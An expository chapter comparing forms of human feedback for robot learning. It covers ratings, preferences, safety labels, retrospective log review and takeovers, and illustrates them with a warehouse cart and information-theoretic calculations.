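TAMER's predictions work best if the same action in the same state always gets the same rating. Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of this idea. The experimenters asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told each person that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and for two episodes it behaved accordingly. In the third episode, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route.

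People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the third episode was identical for every group, but its median rating was +24 if the dog had been bad before, −23.5 if it had been alright and −18 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people rate an action against what the agent usually does. The advantage function expresses this comparison:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

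Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from s onward. Suppose the cart is close to the right-hand shelf and its three available actions have the invented values below. The last two columns give each action's advantage for an early policy that nearly always steers right and a later one that nearly always steers left.

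| Action | Value | Advantage, early policy | Advantage, later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer right | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Go straight | 5 | +3 | −4 |
| Steer left | 9 | +7 | 0 |

An operator might rate going straight as good in the first week, because it is better than steering into the shelf, but as bad in the third week. TAMER would fit one prediction to both ratings.

MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative, COACH, shares its name with an unrelated method in which a trainer presses "more" or "less". A positive rating makes the action more likely in that state, a negative one makes it less likely, and a stronger rating has a larger effect. If the ratings match the advantage, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve. Trainers can stop rating an action once the agent has adopted it, because its advantage is then zero. But people can only estimate the agent's policy by watching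 the agent, so their ratings will match the advantage imperfectly.

MacGlashan and colleagues saw this difference on a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. For staying still, they gave many rewards in quick succession. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered the reward it predicted for staying still until that fell below its prediction for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have made staying still more likely.

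With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following the ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of them and failed on the two that the trainer taught in stages. But one of the researchers, who knew how COACH was supposed to work, did all the training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

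COACH's view of ratings makes old ones harder to reuse than action labels. Last month's "good" for going straight may now be misleading.

### Choosing the better of two runs

A person who cannot settle on a score for a run may still be able to pick the better of two. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians, turns such choices into scores. If R_A and R_B are the learned scores of runs A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

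e^(R_A) / ( e^(R_A) + e^(R_B) ).

Zhu and colleagues applied this formula to costs, and here too a run's score is usually the sum of its steps' scores.

Suppose the cart drives down the aisle twice, and the current scores are 2 for run A and 1 for run B. The model gives a 73% chance that the operator prefers A. The operator chooses B, because A passed too close to the glassware. Training lowers A's score and raises B's, each in proportion to the probability the model gave to A. With a learning rate of 1, A falls by 0.73 to 1.27 and B rises by 0.73 to 1.73, so the model now gives B a 61% chance. After many such comparisons, reinforcement learning can train the cart to drive in ways that score highly.

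Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of −50 and −51 would also give 73%, so a preference doesn't show whether either run was acceptable. If both runs scraped the shelf, the operator can still prefer the one that scraped it less. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, that two demonstrations may both be good or both be bad. They add that beginners find it extremely hard to rank demonstrations, especially incomplete ones. Judging each run by itself is more useful for safety.

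### Learning what is unsafe from yes-or-no labels

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) separate the reward for doing a task from the cost of doing it unsafely. In driving, for example, engineers can easily write a reward for reaching the destination quickly, but would struggle to list every kind of dangerous driving. The agent therefore learns the cost function from an evaluator, who watches an episode afterwards and labels each segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step, and safe otherwise. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping the total cost below a known limit.

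A label on a long segment leaves open which step was unsafe. Suppose a run down the aisle lasts 50 seconds, at ten commands a second, and the cart scrapes a shelf for half a second. Five of the 500 steps were unsafe, but the label "unsafe" covers all of them. The program gives every step the label of its segment and relies on other runs to correct the 495 mistakes. Its estimate of the chance that a step is safe is

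p = n_safe / ( n_safe + n_unsafe )

where n_safe and n_unsafe count how often that step occurred in segments with each label. It treats a step as unsafe if p is below one half. Driving down the middle of the aisle might occur 70 times in safe runs and 30 times in unsafe ones, which gives 0.7. Scraping the shelf never occurs in a safe run, so it gets 0. But slowing down beside the glassware, which is harmless, might occur 10 times in safe runs and 20 times in runs that ended in a scrape. Its estimate is 0.33, and the cart learns to avoid it.

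If the evaluator makes no errors, these mistakes always overestimate danger, because a segment containing a truly unsafe step is never labelled safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. The proof assumes that every step is inherently safe or unsafe, that the labels are correct and that every possible state and action has appeared in the labelled data.

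In practice, a neural network only approximates this ideal solution. An agent that learned from whole-episode labels to circle between two boundaries still crossed them in 1.9% of its steps. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, agents earned roughly 80% or more of the reward from the best run of a standard method given the true costs. The overestimate can also persist, because an agent that avoids a harmless state will not collect the labels needed to correct it.

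To save labels, the program shows the evaluator only episodes with enough states that it has not seen before. The number still varied enormously with the length of the segments:

| Type of task | Each label covers | Episodes shown | Labels, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within a permitted area | Whole episode | 647–3,939 | 650–3,900 |
| Staying below a speed limit | Whole episode | 1,925–4,170 | 1,900–4,200 |
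| Avoiding obstacles | One step | 3,368–7,892 | 3.4–7.9 million |
| Driving in traffic | One step | 2,912–6,242 | Up to 290,000–620,000 |

Whole-episode labels did not work for the obstacle tasks because contact was too brief to locate within an episode. In traffic, the untrained car was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, so the program could have learned nothing from the labels. At the 0.8 seconds per judgement that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong, 7.9 million labels would take 73 days without a break. A human evaluator therefore could not label these tasks unless one label can cover many obviously safe steps.

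An evaluator who labels whole episodes still has to watch them, so the number of labels understates the effort. The circling task needed about 890 labels, each a single key press. If its 500-step episodes ran at the cart's ten steps a second, the evaluator would have to watch for more than 12 hours.

Unlike action labels, which describe movements for a particular body, a learned cost function can be used to train a robot with a different body. Chirra and colleagues learned the costs of two tasks with one simulated robot and used them to train another with a different body. The second robot earned somewhat less reward than one trained on the true costs, but was no less safe.

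### Asking before the agent acts

Chirra and colleagues' agents have to do something unsafe before an evaluator can label it. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, designed a method, SABRE, that asks first. It starts with a set of candidate rules for what is safe and a policy that is known to be safe, such as not moving. It then repeats four steps:

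1. Rule out every candidate that conflicts with a label.
2. Allow only actions that all the remaining candidates count as safe.
3. Within those limits, send the agent to states where the candidates disagree about some action.
4. Between episodes, ask a person whether those actions would be safe.

Suppose every candidate rule for the cart has the form "a command is safe if it leaves more than d centimetres to the shelf", with d unknown. A person has labelled a command that would leave 50 centimetres as safe and one that would leave 10 as unsafe. For now, the cart has to keep at least 50 centimetres away. The program next requests a label for a command that would leave 30. If the person labels it safe, the cart may go that close. If not, the cart must still keep 50 centimetres away, but the program has narrowed the range for d. The cart doesn't have to try the command in either case.

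Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training and that its final policy is safe. With high probability, that policy's return is within a chosen margin ε of the best safe policy's. For episodes of length H, the number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε, while the number of labels grows only as H² log(1/ε), ignoring factors for the complexity of the task and the rules. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply the episodes by at least ten but only double the labels.

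The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true rule has to be among the candidates, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. The labels also have to be correct, because one wrong "safe" label could rule out the true rule and permit a collision. The person also has to foresee what a command would do. In a small simulated test with five-step episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and asked for labels on about 0.2% of the states and actions it encountered.

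### From simulated raters to real ones

Both sets of safety labels were simulated. Bennett and colleagues used error-free labels, and Chirra and colleagues used a program that knew the true costs, though they acknowledge that human feedback would be noisier. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes Policy Shaping, another method that learns from ratings of single actions, for also using a simulated rater in its experiments. Simulation is a reasonable first test, since a method that fails with perfect labels is unlikely to succeed with worse ones. But it cannot show whether people would notice danger or report it.

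In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) looked for research on robots that learn from real people's feedback and measurably affect those people. They found 20 papers from 2020 to 2025. At least ten had fewer than 25 participants, and only one measured how safe people felt.

Coroiu and colleagues then ran their own experiment in virtual reality. Participants sorted the contents of crates by colour in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought the crates and took them to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. It stopped automatically whenever it came within a metre of anyone. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group could open the question whenever they liked, while the other got a prompt after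 every third crate that reached the belt. After sessions of up to 15 minutes, participants filled in questionnaires about workload, perceived safety and sense of control.

| | Prompted | Self-initiated |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average responses per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Positive responses | 93% | 78% |

Prompting produced almost twice as many ratings, with no credible difference in workload or in the time people spent on each response. But the self-initiated ratings reflected perceived safety better. In that group, the odds of a thumbs-up rose by a factor of about 2.9 with each additional unit on the normalised perceived-safety score, while in the prompted group they hardly changed. The size of the difference is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the ratio between the two effects runs from about 1.1 to 6.7.

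Although people in the self-initiated group gave fewer ratings overall, the averages also imply that they gave about 1.2 negative ratings each, compared with about 0.6 in the prompted group, presumably because they opened the rating question when something bothered them.

Coroiu and colleagues suggest that self-initiated ratings were also more sensitive to physical danger, measured by how soon the robot would have hit someone on its current course. The evidence for this is weak because the interval includes zero and the estimates do not clearly show greater sensitivity.

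They name two limits of the prompted condition. The prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged a positive answer. The robot also always stopped in time, so its distance was literally "sufficient" even when it made people uncomfortable. They recruited participants from their own institute and call the experiment exploratory.

Coroiu and colleagues excluded another four people who completed the experiment but gave no feedback, and they do not report which group these four were in. If all four could choose when to respond, 4 of the 27 people in that group never did, and the comparison leaves out the main weakness of self-initiated feedback. A warehouse that relied on such feedback could not tell whether a silent worker was satisfied or had forgotten about the button.

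Participants gave these ratings while doing another job, so this method would take far less attention than any that needs a dedicated supervisor. But the researchers did not train a robot on the ratings. They also measured perceived safety only once, at the end, so the results do not show whether a thumbs-down identified the right moment.

### Rating progress instead of quality

Safety labels are especially unreliable when people's standards change. Chirra and colleagues' proof depends on a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe, but Wang and colleagues found that people correct a competent robot more readily than a poor one. An operator may accept a 20-centimetre gap while a cart is still hitting the shelf, then reject the same gap once the cart usually keeps to the middle. The same state would then get both labels, and the program would no longer err only on the side of caution.

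Yu and colleagues try to give raters a fixed reference. They ask how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 100, so that everyone can measure against the same start and finish. They showed 36 people recordings of a robot making tea. Half gave progress ratings throughout each recording, and half gave ordinary quality ratings. These are the averages at the last step:

| What the robot did | Quality | Progress |
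|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 95.1 | 91.5 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table but finished | 62.7 | 89.0 |
| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 82.0 | 94.1 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 23.1 | 61.3 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and failed | 91.0 | 23.4 |

In the last row, people gave a failed run 91 for quality because the robot's later movements looked good, while the progress rating showed that most of the task was undone. People also differed less in their progress ratings than in their quality ratings whenever the robot made a mistake, though the evidence was clear for only two of the four flawed recordings. In a separate test with 40 people and simpler tasks, progress ratings took no more time or effort than quality ratings.

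The second row shows why progress ratings are a poor measure of safety. Dropping the cup hardly affected the ratings, because the robot still made the tea. A cart that knocked a glass off the shelf on its way to the right bay could also score close to 100, so the operator would need to separately label the run as unsafe.

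## The case for reviewing logged episodes afterwards

An operator supervising the cart gets one chance to notice each drift and a second or two to react. Someone who reviews the recording later can skip the uneventful parts, replay the moments before a scrape and trace it to the steering command that caused it. Supporters of retrospective review argue that this takes less attention and no fast reflexes. They also expect better labels, because the reviewer already knows how the run ended.

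In the warehouse example, suppose the reviewer plays the ten-minute recording at four times normal speed and spends 26 seconds marking each of the two drifts. That takes 202 seconds. Putting the fallen box back takes another minute, so the total is 262 seconds instead of 660, a saving of about 60%. But nobody was there to steer, so the cart may have knocked down more than one box.

### What a reviewer marks

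| Mark | Example in the aisle | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | The cart reached bay 4 without touching a shelf | Imitate only successful runs, or train a value function |
| First bad moment, or an interval around it | The drift began between 31 and 33 seconds | Cut out the bad part, or penalise it |
| Failure type | "Collision" or "wrong aisle" | Decide which demonstrations or corrections to collect next |
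| Progress | Halfway at 20 seconds, no further at 40 | Train a value function |
| Unsafe stretch | Too close to the glassware from 31 to 34 seconds | Train a cost function |

Reviewers can also add details to live feedback, such as how late a stop came. Belkhale and colleagues found that reviewers are less reliable at naming a robot's movements.

Cabi and colleagues (2019) used an early way of recording progress, called reward sketching, in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. People watched a recorded episode and drew a curve that rose as the robot got closer to its goal. A model learned to predict these curves and then labelled the rest of the stored recordings so that a policy could learn from them.

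Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, ask for much less than a whole curve. Their robot makes sandwiches in six stages, one for each ingredient. For a failed run, the reviewer reports only how many stages the robot completed before its mistake, and a program calculates a value for every half second. In a successful run with N samples, sample k gets the value

v_k = γ^(N − 1 − k), with γ = 0.99,

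which rises to 1 at the end. A failed run follows the same curve until the failing stage begins, at sample f. After that, the value shrinks by 1% per sample:

v_k = v_f × γ^(k − f)

Suppose a run down the aisle lasts 50 seconds, giving 100 samples, and the cart passes two of four bays before it scrapes a shelf. The value climbs from 0.37 to 0.61 at the halfway point, then falls back to 0.37. A simpler method would assign 0 to every moment of the failed run, and the program would learn that driving properly past the first two bays predicts a collision. The formula treats all stages as equally long, so the fall may start several seconds too early or too late.

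Sa and colleagues trained the same network on five versions of these labels. Its error with this version was about 3.5 times lower than with the next best. But they measured the error against each version's own labels, so the lower error shows only that these labels were the easiest to learn, not that they were the most accurate. This version also produced the smallest gap between the values predicted for successful and failed runs.

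### Marking where a failure began

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded how long reviewing took. They ran a vision-language-action model on simulated kitchen and study tasks, such as putting a book into a desk organiser. A program picked out the runs that the robot had not finished within 1.5 times the usual demonstration length. After further checks, 1,805 of the 11,190 runs remained as usable failures. One person annotated 753 of these, enough to fill the quota for nearly every task, and so had to look at fewer than 7% of all runs.

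For each failure, the annotator marked the earliest frame where it might have begun and the frame by which it had certainly happened. The target length for this interval was half a second to two seconds, and the annotator was told to widen it when in doubt. For the cart, the interval might run from the first wrong steering command to the moment the cart touches the shelf.

The annotator also chose a failure type. Putting an object in the wrong place and picking up the wrong object each accounted for about 30% of the failures the researchers kept, and collisions for about 15%. On harder tasks, which included unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions, most failures came from choosing the wrong object or missing a grasp. Someone planning the next round of training could use such counts to decide what data to collect.

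Reviewing the runs afterwards let the annotator correct some of the program's mistakes. The annotator found no failure in 26 of the runs the program had selected, and in 24 of those the robot had only finished late. But the first explanation of a failure could also be wrong. In one run, the annotator marked the moment when the robot put an object in the wrong place. The same person later tried to correct the robot from that point and gave up three times. The researchers then changed the failure type to "wrong object" and moved the interval earlier.

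Selecting runs by how long they take saves a lot of reviewing, but it would be risky in the warehouse because the reviewer would never see a run in which the cart scraped a shelf and still arrived on time.

### Returning to the failure to record a recovery

A marked interval shows where the robot went wrong but not how to recover. Li and colleagues had the annotator demonstrate the recoveries too. The program chose ten random moments from each interval and restored each one in the simulator, which can return exactly to any recorded moment. The annotator then took over with a 3D mouse and, after a failed attempt, tried again from the same moment.

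| | Annotations | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 756 records | 2,823 attempts, 2,400 accepted |
| Recorded human time | 5.4 hours | 14.0 hours |
| Average | 26 s per record | 18 s per attempt, 21 s per accepted recovery |

An annotation took slightly longer than a recovery, but one annotation was enough for ten recoveries. Each failure used for training therefore needed about 26 seconds of annotation and 210 seconds of active control. The recorded times cover only these two activities. On a real robot, the recoveries would have taken much more time, because an operator has to wait for a failure and someone has to reset the scene.

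Li and colleagues then trained several policies from the same base policy, with the same number of updates for each. They tested them on failures from other runs, starting from the middle of the marked interval, and also from the ordinary beginning of each task:

| Training data | Recovered from a failure | Succeeded from an ordinary start |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| More of the original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
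| Recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Recoveries and demonstrations, half each | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Recoveries and marked failures | 53.5% | 19.7% |

The first column of results covers the three easiest difficulty levels, and the second covers all five. Imitating the recoveries raised the success rate after a failure by 29.4 percentage points compared with more training on demonstrations.

The last row shows whether the marked failures are themselves useful as training data. The program gave a reward of +1 at the end of each recovery and −1 at the middle of each marked interval, and trained a value function on these rewards. The policy then trained more often on actions that the value function rated as better than expected. This scored 1.5 points higher than plain imitation of the recoveries (95% interval −2.2 to +5.1), so the marked failures brought no clear benefit.

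The value function may be the cause. On average, it gave more weight to actions from failed runs than to recoveries, the reverse of what the researchers intended. Recoveries still made up about 95% of the training samples, however. A version trained without failed runs did 4.6 points worse, which suggests the failures contained some useful information, but that comparison was exploratory.

Training on recoveries also made the robot much worse at doing the task from the beginning. Part of the reason was that the 3D mouse allowed only slow movements. The policy learned the same slow pace, and 73.5% of its runs from ordinary starts ran out of time after one minute. Mixing in demonstrations reduced the drop in performance from 30.0 to 16.5 points. But with a stricter time limit, the mixed policy succeeded in only 2.7% of runs and the policy trained on recoveries alone in 0.5%, compared with 33.6%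 for the base policy. A warehouse that trained its cart only on recoveries could end up with a cart that rarely finishes a delivery on time.

One of the researchers, who knew the hypotheses, provided all the annotations and takeovers. The researchers trained each policy only once, so another training run might have given different results.

### Keeping the good parts of a run

Some logged episodes already contain useful recoveries, along with the mistakes that came before them. For example, a cart may drift towards a shelf, stop, back away and drive on. A policy that imitates the whole run may learn to drift first and recover afterwards, but if the engineers discard the run, they lose the recovery.

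Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, cut such runs into four kinds of segment:

- progress towards the goal, which they keep;
- recovery from a mistake, which they also keep;
- idling, which they discard;
- actions that lead to a failure, which they discard.

They found no reliable way to use the failing actions as examples of what to avoid. The next round of training combines the kept segments with demonstrations and takeovers in roughly equal shares.

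Zhai and colleagues use a model to do the cutting because they consider manual inspection too slow for a fleet of robots. But training that model required a lot of manual review. Annotators marked moments when the task's state changed, rated progress from −100 to 100, with negative numbers for states worse than the start, and described what had happened and why. The training set contains about 332,000 of these marks in 24,652 recordings. At Li and colleagues' average of 26 seconds per record, reviewing the recordings would take about 178 hours. The true figure was probably much higher, since each recording had about 13 marks with written explanations.

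Zhai and colleagues tested the system with two people supervising twelve real robots. One walked the floor, reset scenes and pressed a key when a robot needed help. The other took over the robot remotely with virtual-reality equipment. If both worked throughout, each hour of robot operation took ten minutes of human time. They do not report the total hours.

The table gives success rates after the final round of training, which was the first round for the stirrer and the second for the other tasks:

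| Task | Base policy | Takeovers added | Takeovers and kept segments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Loading a laboratory plate reader | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Moving four test tubes | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Preparing a magnetic stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% |

Both trained versions used the same number of takeovers in each round. In the second round, both started from the first-round policy trained with kept segments, so the table probably understates the difference on the first three tasks. Across the seven comparisons in the two rounds, adding the segments made the gain in success 1.5 to 3 times as large. Successful runs per hour also rose, from 10 to 42 on the refrigerator task.

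The robots became slower on three of the four tasks after the first round. Zhai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the takeovers, which taught the policy to make extra recovery movements. In the second round, they say, the better policy produced more direct runs to learn from. On the refrigerator task, the average run took 72 seconds at first, 85 after one round and 67 after two.

These results make a good case for reusing parts of the log, but a weaker one for cutting it. None of the policies trained on the uncut runs, so some of the benefit may have come simply from having more data. The cutting was also not very accurate. The model scored 39.5% out of a possible 100% on a measure of how well it picks out setbacks, and the next best model tested scored 22.0%.

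The time saved by sharing two people among twelve robots can't be attributed to the cutting, because the policies trained only on takeovers came from the same arrangement.

### Labels from takeovers instead of reviewers

Sa and colleagues also conclude that manual review does not scale because a fleet produces more failures than a person can examine. To train a warning system, they had reviewers mark the intervals when the sandwich robot was making a mistake. They then added labels from the takeover log, which already recorded when an operator was in control.

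To allow for the intervention delay, the program starts each mistake label 1.5 seconds earlier and leaves the ambiguous period before that out of training. If an operator took over at 40 seconds, the label would start at 38.5 seconds. The warning system would not train on the period from 35 to 38.5 seconds, and everything before 35 seconds would count as normal unless another takeover was close.

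They compared two warning systems on 24 episodes held out from a set of 134 with takeovers. Both had the same limit on false alarms, 5% of frames:

| | Manual labels only | Manual and takeover labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator reacted | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning time before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

The correct answers in this test also came from takeovers, so the higher precision shows that the second system better matched the operators' decisions about when to intervene. The operators may have missed some mistakes or stepped in unnecessarily. The second system had probably also trained on other episodes from the same set, which would have given it a further advantage. It still used the manual labels, and only 20% of its training frames came from the takeover log, so the test does not show that takeover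 labels could replace manual ones entirely.

Even so, the result weakens the case for replacing takeovers with manual review. Adding labels that took no extra human time improved the warnings considerably, but those labels exist only because somebody took control, so a warehouse that switched to evening reviews would lose them.

Sa and colleagues also used their model's predictions to decide which parts of the log the sandwich policy should learn from. In one version, they left out the moments that the model labelled as failing, much as Zhai and colleagues cut out bad segments. In another, they gave more weight to moments followed by progress. Each version completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 for a policy trained on the same data with extra weight on takeovers but without the model. That difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison policy also picked up an already placed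 ingredient on four occasions, which the other two never did, but the researchers tested the policies in separate sessions and consider the results only suggestive.

Two attempts to have AI systems review the logs, which might solve the problem of scale, did not work. Sa and colleagues had a model identify the stage at which a run failed, but its average error was 21% of the episode's length, and they considered 10% the largest usable error. In an entry to the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics competition with simulated household tasks, comments that AI agents wrote on earlier failures did not help.

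### Damage, missing recoveries and gaps in the log

A review comes too late to prevent damage, and none of these projects relied on reviewing alone. Zhai and colleagues had a person on the floor who could call for a takeover, Sa and colleagues had operators at the controls, and Li and colleagues' robot ran in a simulator, where it could do no real damage. Reviewing by itself suits tasks in which failures do little harm, such as folding cloth. Near fragile goods, someone or something else has to stop the cart, and if a person must watch all day to do that, most of the time saved by reviewing is lost.

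The lack of a recovery is easier to fix. Li and colleagues avoided the drawbacks of DAgger-style labelling by restoring the moment of failure, which is possible only in a simulator. In the real world, someone has to rebuild the situation by hand. Zhai and colleagues' floor operator did something similar, setting up scenes in which the robots often failed. For the cart, an operator could empty a shelf, park the cart beside it at the angle shown in the log, and record how to steer away. This would be safer than taking over next to the glassware, but setting up each recovery might take longer than a live takeover.

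Some failures remain unclear even with unlimited time to replay them. Li and colleagues' annotator marked 19 failures, only about 3% of those reviewed, as uncertain because the images or other evidence were insufficient. But a simulator keeps an unusually complete record, and the cart's log would be poorer. If its only camera faces forwards, the recording will not show a glass that tips over behind it, whereas an operator in the aisle would probably hear the glass break. A reviewer may then mark the run as a success, and the policy will learn to drive that way again. Skipping through the recording also makes it easier to miss a rare failure that the camera did capture.

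## How much each form of feedback tells the learner per second of attention

Marking a drift in the log can take a person longer than steering the cart out of it, but may still be the better use of their time if the cart learns more from the mark. Comparing the two requires measuring both the seconds each takes and how much the learner gains, which information theory can quantify.

### Entropy, information gain and the rate

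Entropy expresses the learner's uncertainty in bits. If the learner gives probability p_i to each possibility i, its entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3 bits. If one of two possibilities has a probability of 90%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because there is little doubt left to resolve.

Information gain is the expected drop in this entropy:

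I(w; c) = H(w) − E_c[ H(w | c) ]

Here w is the unknown, such as how close the cart may go to a shelf, and c is the person's feedback. E_c averages over all the feedback the person might give. Surprising feedback can leave the learner less certain than before, but the average gain is never negative.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, also write the gain the other way round:

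I(w; c) = H(c) − E_w[ H(c | w) ]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew w, because people make mistakes or cannot decide. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the person can give easily. Their example of a bad question involves a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the driver prefers 24.9 or 25.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The answer is essentially random, so both terms are close to 1 bit and the gain is close to zero.

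The rate is then

rate = I(w; c) / T

where T is the attention time. For a whole shift, the total gain has to be divided by the total time, quiet stretches included. Averaging the rates of the separate interventions would leave those stretches out.

### Feedback as a choice among options

To calculate a gain, the learner needs a model of how the person's feedback depends on what the person wants. That is easy to imagine for a preference, but less so for a push on a robot arm or a press of a stop button. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one model for all of them. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. The person usually picks the option whose behaviour is worth most to them:

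P(c | r) = exp( β · r(ψ(c)) ) / Σ exp( β · r(ψ(c′)) ), summed over all options c′

Here r is the reward function that describes what the person wants, and ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for. β describes how reliably the person chooses. The choice is random when β is zero, and the person almost always picks the best option when β is high. With two recorded runs as the options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences.

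| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Two runs | The run itself |
| Stop signal | Press the button or do nothing | Standing still from now on, or carrying on as planned |
| Nudge | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Language correction | Every instruction the person might have used | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
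| Rating | Good or bad | What the robot did, or what the person had expected instead |
| Demonstration | Every path the robot could take | The path itself |

Their scheme does not use the term "takeover", but one can treat a takeover as a stop followed by a demonstration. They also suggest a form of feedback in which a person picks the best segment of a recorded run, which is similar to a reviewer marking the worst segment.

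To show how the model works for the stop signal, suppose the learner has two equally likely guesses about what the cart's operator wants, with invented values. Standing still is worth 0 under both. Under the first, brushing against the shelf is worth −2. Under the second, the operator does not mind a brush, so finishing the run is worth +2. With β set to 1, the operator would press the button with a probability of 88% under the first guess and 12% under the second. A press therefore raises the probability of the first guess from 50% to 88%, and doing nothing raises the second by the same amount, so the learner gains 0.47 bits either way.

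The number of options a person chooses from limits how much the choice can tell the learner. A choice between two options can provide at most 1 bit, and a choice among n at most log₂ n. RT-H's training data contained more than 2,500 phrases, so choosing one could in principle provide about 11 bits. A person giving a demonstration has far more options, but how much the demonstration teaches depends on what those options have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can reach its goal by crossing a rug or going round it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the answer shows whether the rug matters but nothing about the goal. A demonstration also shows that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have chosen a path that ended elsewhere.

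The person's choice of feedback format can be evidence too. An operator who has both a joystick and a stop button and presses the button has decided against steering. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and argue that a learner can learn more from the same feedback by taking it into account. But the learner has to guess which options the person was considering. If the joystick was out of reach, the operator never decided against it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

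The scale also measures only how much the learner finds out about what the person wants. HG-DAgger and similar methods use takeovers to learn the movements themselves. A policy may be unable to make a movement even when the reward is fully known, and more information about the reward would not teach it that movement.

### An invented example: how close may the cart go?

The numbers in this example are invented. The cart has to learn how far its operator wants it to stay from a shelf of glassware. Eight distances are equally likely, from 0.2 to 0.9 metres in steps of 0.1, so the cart needs 3 bits of information to identify the right one.

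First, the cart drives past the shelf 0.55 metres away, and the operator rates the pass as acceptable or too close. The pass would be acceptable under four of the eight possible answers and too close under the other four, so a reliable rating provides 1 bit. If one rating in ten is wrong, a rating provides only 0.53 bits. Watching the pass takes six seconds and rating it takes one, so the reliable rating provides 0.14 bits per second and the unreliable one 0.08.

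Next, the cart moves slowly towards the shelf until the operator presses the stop button. If the operator reacts instantly, the cart stops at the distance the operator wants and gains all 3 bits. A real operator takes time to react. Suppose the cart is equally likely to stop on time or travel another 0.1 metres. A stop at 0.4 metres could then mean that the operator wants 0.4 or 0.5. Only the two extreme readings, 0.9 and 0.1, each match a single distance. The average gain is about 2.1 bits, or 0.30 bits per second over the same six seconds of watching and one of responding.

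With a takeover, the operator spends 14 seconds steering the cart away instead of one second pressing a button. The timing of the takeover gives the learner the same information as the stop, so the gain is again 2.1 bits, but over 20 seconds of attention, or 0.11 bits per second. The takeover also produces action labels, but these don't count toward the gain because they add no information about the required distance.

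By this measure the stop button is almost three times as good as the takeover, but the example assumes that the cart approaches the shelf on every pass. In ordinary work it might do so once in twenty passes and otherwise stay more than 0.9 metres away, where the operator's silence gives the learner no information. The operator would then watch for 120 seconds to give one piece of feedback. The rate would fall to 0.018 bits per second for the stop and 0.016 for the takeover, so the extra time spent steering in a takeover would make little difference.

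The result also changes if the cart has to learn which of four equally likely manoeuvres will get it safely away from the shelf. It then needs another 2 bits, which the takeover provides but the stop does not.

| Bits per second | Approach on every pass | Approach on one pass in twenty | Watching not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.30 | 0.018 | 2.1 |
| Takeover, distance only | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.15 |
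| Takeover, distance and manoeuvre | 0.21 | 0.031 | 0.29 |

When the cart has to learn both things and rarely comes near the shelf, the takeover is the better use of the operator's time. The last column applies to a warehouse that would post an operator in the aisle anyway to protect the glassware. In that case, only the extra seconds spent responding count, and the stop button gives the cart far more information per second, as long as the cart can find its own way out.

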